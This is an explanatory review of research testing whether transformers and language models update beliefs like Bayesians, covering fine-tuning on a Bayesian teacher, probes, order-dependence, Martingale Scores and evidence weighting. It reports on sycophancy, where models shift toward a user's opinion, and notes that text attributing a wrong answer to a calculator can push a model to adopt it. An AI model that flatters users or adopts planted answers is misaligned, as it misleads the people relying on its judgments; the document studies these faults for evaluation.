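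Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that a network can't pass by memorizing. In one, a secret code pairs 20 symbols with 20 others. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a new symbol. After twelve pairs, the exact probability of each of the eight unused partners is 1/8. The network trains on 100,000 of about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, so it has to learn to rule out the partners already used.

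They mostly score a network by entropy, a measure of how spread out its prediction is. They also compare the full distributions, because a network that gave 1/8 to each of eight partners already used would get a perfect entropy score and always be wrong. For new symbols in the code task, the transformer's probability for any set of answers differed from the exact one by at most 0.027 on average. In a task where a hidden state moves at random among five values and the network predicts what the state will emit, the figure was 0.018.

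Agarwal and colleagues call this the first empirical proof that such networks can reproduce exact Bayesian posteriors, which undersells the work from 2020 and 2023. Their more distinctive claim is that different types of network can carry out different parts of Bayesian inference:

- accumulating evidence about something fixed;
- moving beliefs forward when the hidden state changes;
- looking up an earlier observation by its content.

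Transformers did all of these. To test the last one, the researchers showed each network 16 cue-target pairs, then asked for the targets of particular cues. The transformer got every answer right, Mamba, a newer design that compresses the past into a running summary, got 97.8 per cent right, and an LSTM did no better than chance.

They also conclude that LSTMs fail when the hidden state changes. The changing-coins result is evidence against a general version of that claim, because an LSTM matched the exact algorithm on that task. One difference is that the coins changed by the same rules in every sequence, so the LSTM could store those rules in its weights. In the later task, each sequence had its own rules, which the network had to read from the start of the input. A designer choosing an architecture should therefore consider which parts of the model will vary from case to case.

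Agarwal and colleagues also claim exact inference only for elimination and for tracking a hidden state, and explicitly not for choosing among models in general. Reuter and colleagues went beyond prediction in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), training transformers to produce samples from the posterior over a statistical model's parameters.

None of this shows that a network stores a prior and multiplies it by likelihoods. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that the Bayesian account is compatible with quite different internal algorithms, such as one that approximates gradient descent, as long as they predict well on some of the training tasks.

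### Copying a Bayesian's guesses

Training from scratch on simulated tasks suits a specialized predictor. A designer who starts with an existing language model can instead fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a system that follows Bayes' rule.

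Their main task is recommending flights. In each of five rounds, a simulated user considers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one and is then told which one the user chose. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 5^4 − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one with no preferences at all.

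With only 624 users, exact updating is easy. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by giving each user the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining users' preferences and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. On new sets of flights, it picks the user's choice 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

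The language models did far worse, and most barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37 per cent after both one round and five. Giving it 30 rounds or asking it to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 per cent, and people who played the assistant rose from 39 to 47. These models were available by spring 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are most useful as a baseline for the training that followed.

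Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models in two ways. In oracle teaching, a model learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, it learned from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, whose early recommendations were often wrong. Each model was trained on 6,240 conversations about flights, ten per user. The table gives accuracy in per cent after five rounds, including on two tasks that the fine-tuning did not cover.

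| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
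| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models trained on a flight task learned more from a Bayesian model's guesses, even though some were wrong, than from correct answers. The advantage carried over to hotels and to a shopping task with real product descriptions, for which a Bayesian model would be hard to write. For Qwen, the advantage on the shopping task was only three points. Fine-tuning directly on shopping conversations still worked better than either kind of flight training.

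By the log-loss argument, training on right answers is enough if it fully succeeds, because the predictor with the lowest loss on users' actual choices is a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the 624 users. But here each model went through its conversations only once. When a user has revealed little, their next choice depends largely on preferences that nobody could infer yet, so it is a noisy training example. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends almost entirely on what the conversation has shown, so it is a cleaner example of how past choices should affect the next recommendation. That probably explains much of the gap between training on right answers and training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. A shortage of data doesn't explain it, because Qiu and colleagues tried more examples and saw no significant improvement. They also tested two possible confounds and concluded that the Bayesian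 signal itself made the difference.

Five hundred human participants stated their preferences and then chose flights. The original models predicted these choices well after a single round, probably because most people like cheap flights, but they got no better with more rounds. They had a good prior for human travellers but hardly updated it. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. The Bayesian-taught ones always beat the oracle-taught ones, but beat the original models in only some model families. Measuring accuracy only once, early on, could therefore easily lead a tester to prefer a model that doesn't learn.

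The Bayesian-taught models also did better with these participants than the Bayesian Assistant. People sometimes chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences, and because the Assistant's likelihoods are all one or zero, a single such choice can permanently rule out the user's real preferences. The models had learned an approximate version of the rule, which seems to have been less sensitive to these choices. A designer who expected careless users could build that tolerance into the teacher by giving choices that conflict with a user's preferences a small probability instead of zero.

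Imitation also lets the designer choose the update rule, which training on real outcomes does not. If training succeeds, a network trained on outcomes learns the Bayesian rule for its tasks, while one trained on a teacher's answers learns the teacher's rule, which could instead forget old evidence or count new evidence at half strength. But the Bayesian Assistant passed on only its top recommendation, and a network best imitates a teacher that always picks one flight by being certain of that flight, so the teacher should supply its probabilities if they matter.

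### Looking for the update inside the network

A model might match a Bayesian's recommendations without holding anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the models from the flight study, mainly Gemma. They set four requirements:

1. The model acts like the Bayesian Assistant.
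2. Its internal activity represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice by comparing expected utility, as the Assistant does.

On the first, they measured Bayes accuracy, the share of cases in which a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.84 and the oracle-taught model 0.69, while the original was near the chance level of 0.33. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model, as exact updating requires. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice, with an average probability of 52 per cent, against 17 per cent for the third. For the oracle-taught model, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

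To test the second requirement, the researchers used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. From roughly the fifteenth of the model's 42 layers onwards, probes could approximately recover the Assistant's beliefs before and after the last choice. The table gives the best results. Divergence measures distance from the Assistant's beliefs, so lower is better. A probe that treated all strengths of preference as equally likely would score between 0.62 and 0.77 on the prior, depending on the feature.

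| Quantity | Bayesian-taught | Oracle-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior (divergence) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

As a stand-in for the likelihood, the probe's target was the change in the Assistant's beliefs from one round to the next, which depends on the prior as well as the evidence. A successful probe therefore shows that the network's activity tracks how far beliefs should move, but not that the network represents the strength of the evidence separately. The models also didn't behave more accurately in cases where the prior was decoded more accurately, which left open whether they used these beliefs at all.

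Testing the third requirement requires an intervention. For each feature, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the network's activity over the 500 conversations in which the Assistant had the strongest beliefs in a given direction, such as a preference for long flights. They then blended this average into the network's activity during a new conversation and checked whether the network's recommendation changed or stayed the same whenever the Assistant's would. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

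The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77, and replacing the average with random activity had almost no effect. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 positions in the text, because changing one layer at one position did nothing. Editing the top layers didn't work, although probes could still read the beliefs there. The oracle-taught model scored 0.52 in the main analysis and 0.54 in the detailed results. These scores may understate how far it relies on its beliefs, since the researchers chose the layers and positions to suit the Bayesian-taught model.

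They also swapped beliefs between the two models. Beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model raised the oracle-taught model's score to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score to 0.61. If the models had differed only in their beliefs, each should have reached the other's original score. Each moved only part of the way, which suggests that they also differ in how they use their beliefs.

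For the fourth requirement, the researchers fed the beliefs their probes had decoded into the Bayesian Assistant's decision procedure. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's Bayes accuracy only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The oracle-taught model's accuracy rose more, from 0.69 to 0.78, so that model apparently encoded useful information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

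The results are weaker outside Gemma. Llama showed the same pattern, but editing beliefs had a smaller effect. In Qwen, editing beliefs worked little better than chance, and the decision procedure helped both versions about equally. Bayesian teaching also improved Qwen's recommendations, so better updating in a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that a tester will find usable beliefs inside the model.

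The researchers also tested whether the Bayesian-taught model carries a running belief from round to round, by blocking some of the connections through which later parts of the text draw on earlier parts. When the model could pass information along only one round at a time, its Bayes accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When it could gather evidence from all the rounds at the end, but not update in between, accuracy fell only to 0.68. Neither route accounts for everything the model does, but the second comes closer. The second route resembles the ur-prior design, which recomputes beliefs from a stored log of the evidence. A transformer's input is such a log, so the transformer may have no stored posterior for an engineer to inspect or correct between rounds.

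Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that the Bayesian-taught model meets the first two requirements and partly meets the others. Their edits replaced only the prior. To show that the network combines a prior with evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, researchers would also have to change how much weight it gives a user's choice, hold the prior fixed, and find that its beliefs shift by the right amount.

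## Checking whether a trained system's updates fit together

The Bayesian Assistant supplied a right answer for every flight recommendation, but testers rarely have one outside invented tasks. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) notes that in medicine, science and law, the evidence often leaves no single correct answer. Testers can still compare a system's probabilities with one another, because some combinations can't all be right. But a system can be perfectly coherent, meaning that its probabilities fit together, and still be nearly always wrong.

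### Letting a model continue its own data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how language models update in context. Their main test has three steps:

1. Show the model a series of observations.
2. Have it generate many possible continuations.
3. Check whether later generated observations have the same average as the next one.

After seven heads in ten tosses, the uniform-prior system gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. If it generates a head, its prediction rises to 9/13, and if it generates a tail, the prediction falls to 8/13. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these predictions average 2/3. Suppose a language model also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.75 after generating a head and to 0.60 after generating a tail. Its predictions average 0.70, so on average it becomes more confident of heads without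 observing a new toss. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

They also check for streaks. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.8 after a generated head and 0.4 after a generated tail. Two-thirds of its generated tosses are heads at every position, so its averages match those of the uniform-prior system. But after a generated head, the model gives heads a probability of 0.80 on the next toss and 0.72 on the toss after that, while the uniform-prior system gives 9/13 (about 0.69) for both.

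Falck and colleagues ran these checks on coin tosses, normally distributed numbers and short patient records, using Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 50 real tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated tosses, more models fell outside that range. On one set of normally distributed data, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. The largest GPT-3 model did better on coin tosses than its two successors, perhaps because OpenAI trained those two to follow instructions.

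They also measured uncertainty as the martingale posterior does, by how much the long-run share of heads varied between continuations. As the number of real tosses grew, this variation shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian learner.

These failures matter if someone uses a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has a model simulate the other 50 before deciding whether to continue. If the model's predictions aren't exchangeable, the decision could depend on which patient the model simulates first.

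A failure shows only that the model's prior doesn't treat the observations as exchangeable. The model still conditionalizes on some prior in the wide sense, as does any system that predicts one observation at a time, including the fixed-step coin rule. A Bayesian who suspects that a coin's bias changes would fail too, because their forecasts for distant tosses differ from their forecast for the next one. Falck and colleagues chose data that are exchangeable by design, so a model that doesn't treat them as exchangeable is mistaken about the data.

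Small errors also accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations short and removed outliers. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper, instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which separates real drift from random variation due to sampling.

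### Putting the same evidence in a different order

A more direct test of exchangeability is to shuffle the observations and check whether the prediction changes. Transformers often fail this test. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating, but argue that the useful question is how much the failure reduces accuracy.

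Suppose a model sees seven heads and three tails, and predicts heads with probability 0.72 in one order and 0.62 in another. If the right prediction is 2/3, using one of these orders at random adds an average of 0.008 bits to a log loss of 0.918. The average of the two predictions, 0.67, adds almost nothing. Chlon and colleagues prove that this split holds in general:

average extra loss of one order = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

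The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if every order gives the same prediction.

They also derive a lower limit on the extra loss, which a tester can calculate without knowing the right prediction, provided that the right prediction doesn't depend on order. The tester picks two orders at random, allowing the same one twice, and squares the difference between the predictions they produce. The average extra loss, in natural-log units, is at least half the average of this square. In the example, the extra loss is therefore at least 0.0036 bits. The true figure is more than twice that, but the limit is enough to show that something is wrong.

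The measured gaps from an exact Bayesian predictor were small on simple data. After 256 observations, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 did worse than the exact Bayesian by 0.020 bits per prediction on two-symbol sequences and 0.039 on four-symbol ones. The gap was about half as large for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chlon and colleagues had mixed the forecasts with a uniform forecast, given 1 per cent of the weight, which prevents very large losses.

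By 256 observations, though, most sensible predictors give similar predictions. After four observations, the smaller model's order-averaged prediction was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the running share of heads. It was only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to (k + 1)/(n + 2), as expected, because that formula is also Bayesian. So the results are evidence against simple frequency counting but are little help in identifying which prior the model resembles.

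Much of the order dependence comes from positional encoding, the signal that marks where each item stands in a transformer's input. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without it, and these gave the same prediction whatever order the examples came in. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position count for each example cut the variation by a factor of about 21 and raised the loss slightly. On another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A designer therefore can't remove order from a general-purpose model without harming its performance on tasks where order matters.

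Averaging over several orders is safer, but how much it helps depends on the task. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples left accuracy at about 70 per cent. When the models answered from retrieved passages, averaging reduced log loss per token (a word or part of one) about ten times as much for the Qwen model as for Llama 3.1 8B.

"Bayesian in expectation" overstates these results. Averaging over every order removes order dependence from any predictor, including a bad one, so only the closeness to the exact Bayesian supports the claim. Also, someone who submits a patient's test results once gets the prediction for only one order, and the low average loss doesn't help that patient if a different order would have changed the diagnosis.

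### Asking for each part of Bayes' rule

A tester can also ask a system for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior in separate conversations, then check whether they are consistent. Suppose a system gives a machine fault a probability of 0.2, and gives the warning light a probability of 0.8 of coming on if there is a fault and 0.1 if there isn't. These numbers imply a posterior of 0.67 for a fault once the light is on. If the system reports 0.5 instead, its answers are inconsistent.

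The conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. A report of 0.5 would be right if the prior were 0.11, or if the likelihood ratio were 4:1 instead of 8:1.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this comparison on the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. In one case, the text so far is about literature, and the model gives probabilities to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the speaker's favourite author. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For each pair of options, the researchers calculated two quantities:

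- the expected update, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio;
- the observed update, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds.

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates over 6,460 cases. The table gives it for the smallest and largest models listed in three families, along with the slope of observed against expected updates and the share of updates in the expected direction.

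| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The coefficient rose with model size and with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. But even the best model in the table updated in the wrong direction, judged by its own likelihoods, in about a quarter of cases. All the models were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and none was much larger than 14 billion parameters. The trend may not continue in the far larger models of 2026.

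A correlation also can't detect updates that are consistently too weak. Suppose a system receives evidence of 2:1, 4:1 and 16:1 but changes its odds by factors of only 1.4, 2 and 4. This is tempering with an exponent of 0.5, and its coherence coefficient is a perfect 1. The slope would be 0.5, so a tester should report both the coefficient and the slope.

Every model had a slope below one. This could mean that the models give evidence too little weight, but noise in the likelihoods would also lower the slope. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower where the evidence was less probable, and suspect that their evidence phrases were much less likely than the options those phrases were meant to distinguish.

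Stated probabilities show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, a 2026 study, compared the posteriors that people and two language models reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. The models' posteriors were too low for both men and women, while people's were too low for men and too high for women. Chen and colleagues conclude in their title that language models are not consistently Bayesian.

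Some inconsistencies may come from arithmetic errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models that didn't reason before answering failed to keep their probabilities consistent across many experiments. It traces errors to numerical slips, since the models reconstructed the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly. A designer can fix such slips by giving the model a calculator.

### Predicting the change from the starting belief

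By the martingale property, a system's present belief shouldn't predict which way its belief will move. Almost any single sequence of beliefs fits some Bayesian model, so a tester has to look for a pattern over many questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends at 0.17, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.83. Each belief moved further from 0.5, and M is 0.1. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, because the model tends to become surer of whatever it already favoured.

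They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

- forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket;
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against them;
- whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to question their first view barely helped. Having two copies of a model debate each other helped more, and none of the forecast scores from debates differed significantly from zero.

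On forecasts, combinations of model and method with larger scores were less accurate. At a score of about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were worse than answering 50 per cent every time. He and colleagues did not establish this link for papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to show one.

A system can score zero and still update predictably, because the predictable change can be in the constant. For example, a model that adds 0.05 to every probability scores zero, though anyone could predict its updates. A tester should also check that the constant is zero.

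Noise in the stated prior causes a different problem. If a model's first answer is too high by accident, its next answer will probably be lower, even if its real belief hasn't changed. When the errors in the two answers are independent,

measured score = (true score × V − N) / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the real starting beliefs across questions, and N is the variance of the errors in the first answers. Suppose the real beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.05. A coherent system then scores about −0.04, and a system whose true score is 0.04 appears to score zero. That is about the size of the average He and colleagues found for forecasts.

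This kind of noise makes a positive score more convincing, since the true score is probably larger. For the same reason, a slightly negative score, like many of those for debates about forecasts, is not good evidence that a model overcorrects. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that repeated answers to the same question varied most when their average was in the middle of the range, so the bias may also differ between sets of questions. A tester can remove most of the bias by asking for the prior twice in separate conversations, using one answer as the starting belief and measuring the change from the other. A coherent system then scores zero on average, although noise still shrinks a real effect.

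A wrong prior can skew the test's result in either direction. The martingale property concerns the changes a system expects, but a tester observes the changes that happen. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to each event in one group, of which 80 per cent happen, and 0.4 to each event in another, of which 20 per cent happen. It then receives a report on each event and conditionalizes on it perfectly. The reports are right 80 per cent of the time.

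A probability that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.86 after a favourable report and falls to 0.27 after an unfavourable one. The system's probabilities imply that 56 per cent of these reports will be favourable, which would keep the group's average at 0.60. But 68 per cent are favourable, so the average rises to 0.67. The other group's average falls to 0.33. The Martingale Score is 0.7, far above any in the study, even though the system updated correctly and its only fault was that its initial probabilities were too cautious.

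If an overconfident system gives 0.8 to events that happen 60 per cent of the time and 0.2 to events that happen 40 per cent of the time, the same reports produce a score of about −0.18. The score can therefore make a coherent but underconfident system look stubborn and an overconfident one look open-minded.

Wrong priors are common enough to matter. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that language models updated their predictions about biased coins in a broadly Bayesian way, and attributed the deviations mainly to miscalibrated priors.

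The models in the Martingale Score study received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so a wrong prior is less of an excuse for predictable changes in their confidence. A system that regularly becomes more confident by thinking could learn to start out more confident. The score therefore does reflect a fault, but the fault may lie in the hasty first answer instead of the reasoning. To find out which, the designer needs to test the system on questions with known outcomes. The designer should correct the first answers if the later ones are more accurate, and change how the system reasons if they are less accurate.

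He and colleagues also may not have measured the models' own beliefs. They had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and give a probability after every step, instructing it to give its own assessment as an independent observer. A positive score could therefore mean that the model became more entrenched, or that its argument persuaded GPT-4o in a predictable way. Other judges, including two people, gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This shows that different readers respond similarly to the same text, but not that their responses match the model's belief.

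### Separating flattery from evidence

A system's belief may also change because of who is speaking. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users too readily, but a user's opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it may be justified. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from justified movement by asking for the same probability in three ways. One prompt contains only the evidence, another adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces that person with "I".

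Suppose a model answers 0.60 to the first prompt, 0.65 when Emma holds the view and 0.75 when the user does. Emma's opinion multiplies the odds by 1.24. Attributing the same opinion to the user instead multiplies them by a further 1.62, and this extra factor measures sycophancy.

The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were acceptable in a given country. The models gave their probabilities directly, and the table converts the average results to factors that multiply the odds.

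| Model | Another person's view | Extra effect of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The extra effect was statistically significant for every model, though small for the last two. It doesn't prove flattery, because a user who says "I believe this negotiation will succeed" may be taking part in the negotiation and so know more than Emma. The comparison works best on questions where the user has no special knowledge.

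Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually happened to reduce it when the model had not moved far enough. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second, so the overall error barely changed, and a tester who looked only at that would have missed the effect.

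The posterior used as the standard accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion, so any response to the opinion counts as a departure from Bayes' rule, even if the user is an expert. To complete the test, a tester would also ask the model how likely the user is to hold this opinion if the outcome will occur, and how likely if it won't. If the model gives the same probability in both cases, the opinion is uninformative by the model's own estimates, and moving towards it is inconsistent with them.

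They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's view fell from 3.20 to 1.13, while the effect of another person's view rose from 0.96 to 1.93. The gap between users and other people therefore narrowed partly because the model had become more responsive to other people's views.

Beliefs can also shift over a long conversation in which nobody argues for a view (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, 2025). Such a shift isn't necessarily a fault, because the added text may contain evidence. A useful control is an equally long stretch of irrelevant text. A Bayesian that considers the text equally probable whether or not a hypothesis H is true won't change its probability for H, so any consistent shift is a fault.

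### Deciding which number is the belief

Imran and colleagues measured the probabilities of words, He and colleagues measured another model's reading of an argument, and Atwell and colleagues measured the numbers models stated. The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. For the study of flattery, the table gives the typical gap, when no opinion was present, between a model's posterior and the one implied by its other answers.

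| Model | Asked once | Asked five times, with random variation | Asked how often it would say yes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.420 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.244 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.279 |

Each method made a different model look the most consistent, and the benefit of training also depended on the method. Training on consistent answers lowered the total effect of the user's view on the odds from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2 when Llama 3.2 1B answered once, but raised it from 1.7 to 2.2 when the model answered five times.

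Word probabilities avoid some of this variation but may not measure how strongly a model believes a claim. In the example about authors, the model predicts what a speaker will write next, which depends on both how people talk and what is true. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not match the beliefs a model acts on.

Atwell and colleagues avoid the question by treating stated probabilities as behavioural commitments, whatever underlies them. That is reasonable when a person will rely on the number, but less helpful when the system acts on its own. If a system says a machine has an 80 per cent chance of a fault but turns down a repair contract that costs $70 and pays $100 if there is a fault, then unless it has some reason to avoid the risk, something other than the 80 per cent is guiding its choice.

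*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests separately whether a system's stated beliefs match its decisions and whether those beliefs obey the probability axioms. A system can truthfully report the beliefs it acts on even if they are incoherent, and it could also report coherent probabilities that have no influence on what it does.

A model's belief can also change while its answers stay consistent, in which case checking the answers against one another won't reveal the change. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model might pick a cat and switch to a dog halfway through without contradicting itself, because its earlier answers fit both animals.

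A tester should therefore check whatever the system's users or its own later steps will rely on. If a doctor reads a stated probability, the tester should collect stated probabilities in the wording the doctor will use. If a program acts on the model's choices, the tester should infer probabilities from those choices, for example by varying the price of the repair contract until the system's choice changes. An inconsistency between separate conversations matters less if the system never has to combine them, but a bettor who can open both could use the inconsistency to make a Dutch book against the system.

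## Measuring how much the prior and the evidence count

A system that ends up too close to the latest report may have given its earlier belief too little weight or the report too much. Checking whether its answers are consistent with each other can't distinguish these two errors. Two studies from 2026 vary the earlier belief and the new evidence separately to estimate how much each counts.

### A calculator that reports the wrong answer

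Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, looked at what happens when a language model that could work out an answer for itself receives one from outside. In their example, the model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Before the report arrives, the model already gives some probability to each answer. They propose this law for what happens next:

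final log odds = prior weight × earlier log odds + shift from the evidence

The odds compare the reported answer with another answer. This is the two-exponent form written in logarithms, except that the shift combines everything the report contributes, including trust in its source.

A Bayesian has a prior weight of one because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. In logarithms, this adds the log prior odds to the log likelihood ratio, so the log prior odds have a coefficient of one. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the calculator is right and which mistakes it tends to make, and it doesn't depend on the model's prior odds.

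Suppose a model considers only these two answers and favours 127 by 10,000:1. It gives the calculator a 95 per cent chance of being right, and a 1 per cent chance that an error on this sum would be 137. The calculator is therefore 0.95/(0.05 × 0.01) = 1,900 times as likely to show 137 if that is the answer as it is if the answer is 127. A Bayesian would still favour 127, by about 5:1. With a prior weight of 0.4, the prior odds of 10,000:1 count as 40:1, and the model favours 137 by 48:1.

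### Estimating the prior weight

Kawada and Kellis first recorded the probabilities a model gave to various answers to a problem without any report. They then gave it the same problem with one of those answers attributed to a tool or a user, and measured the probabilities again. Suppose two wrong answers start with log odds of −6 and −2 relative to the correct answer, and rise to 1 and 3 when each is reported. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 2, so the prior weight is 0.5. A Bayesian that treated both reports as equally strong evidence would have kept the gap at 4.

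The prior weight for arithmetic was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The table also gives the prior weight by source and for two other kinds of problem, including logic puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

| Model | Arithmetic, both sources | Arithmetic, from a tool | Arithmetic, from a user | Word problems | Logic puzzles |
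|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
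| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

In arithmetic, every model gave its earlier belief less weight when the answer was labelled as coming from a tool, and Gemma 4 E4B gave it none. The tool label also increased the shift toward the reported answer. Wording had a similar effect, with models adopting a user's wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is". Anyone who can write text that a model reads can therefore make it more likely to adopt a wrong answer by attributing that answer to a calculator.

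Larger models tended to have higher weights on arithmetic and word problems, but not on logic puzzles. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had fairly similar weights on arithmetic but very different weights on logic puzzles. On a quantum-physics task, ten of twelve models gave their earlier odds almost no weight when a tool supplied the answer.

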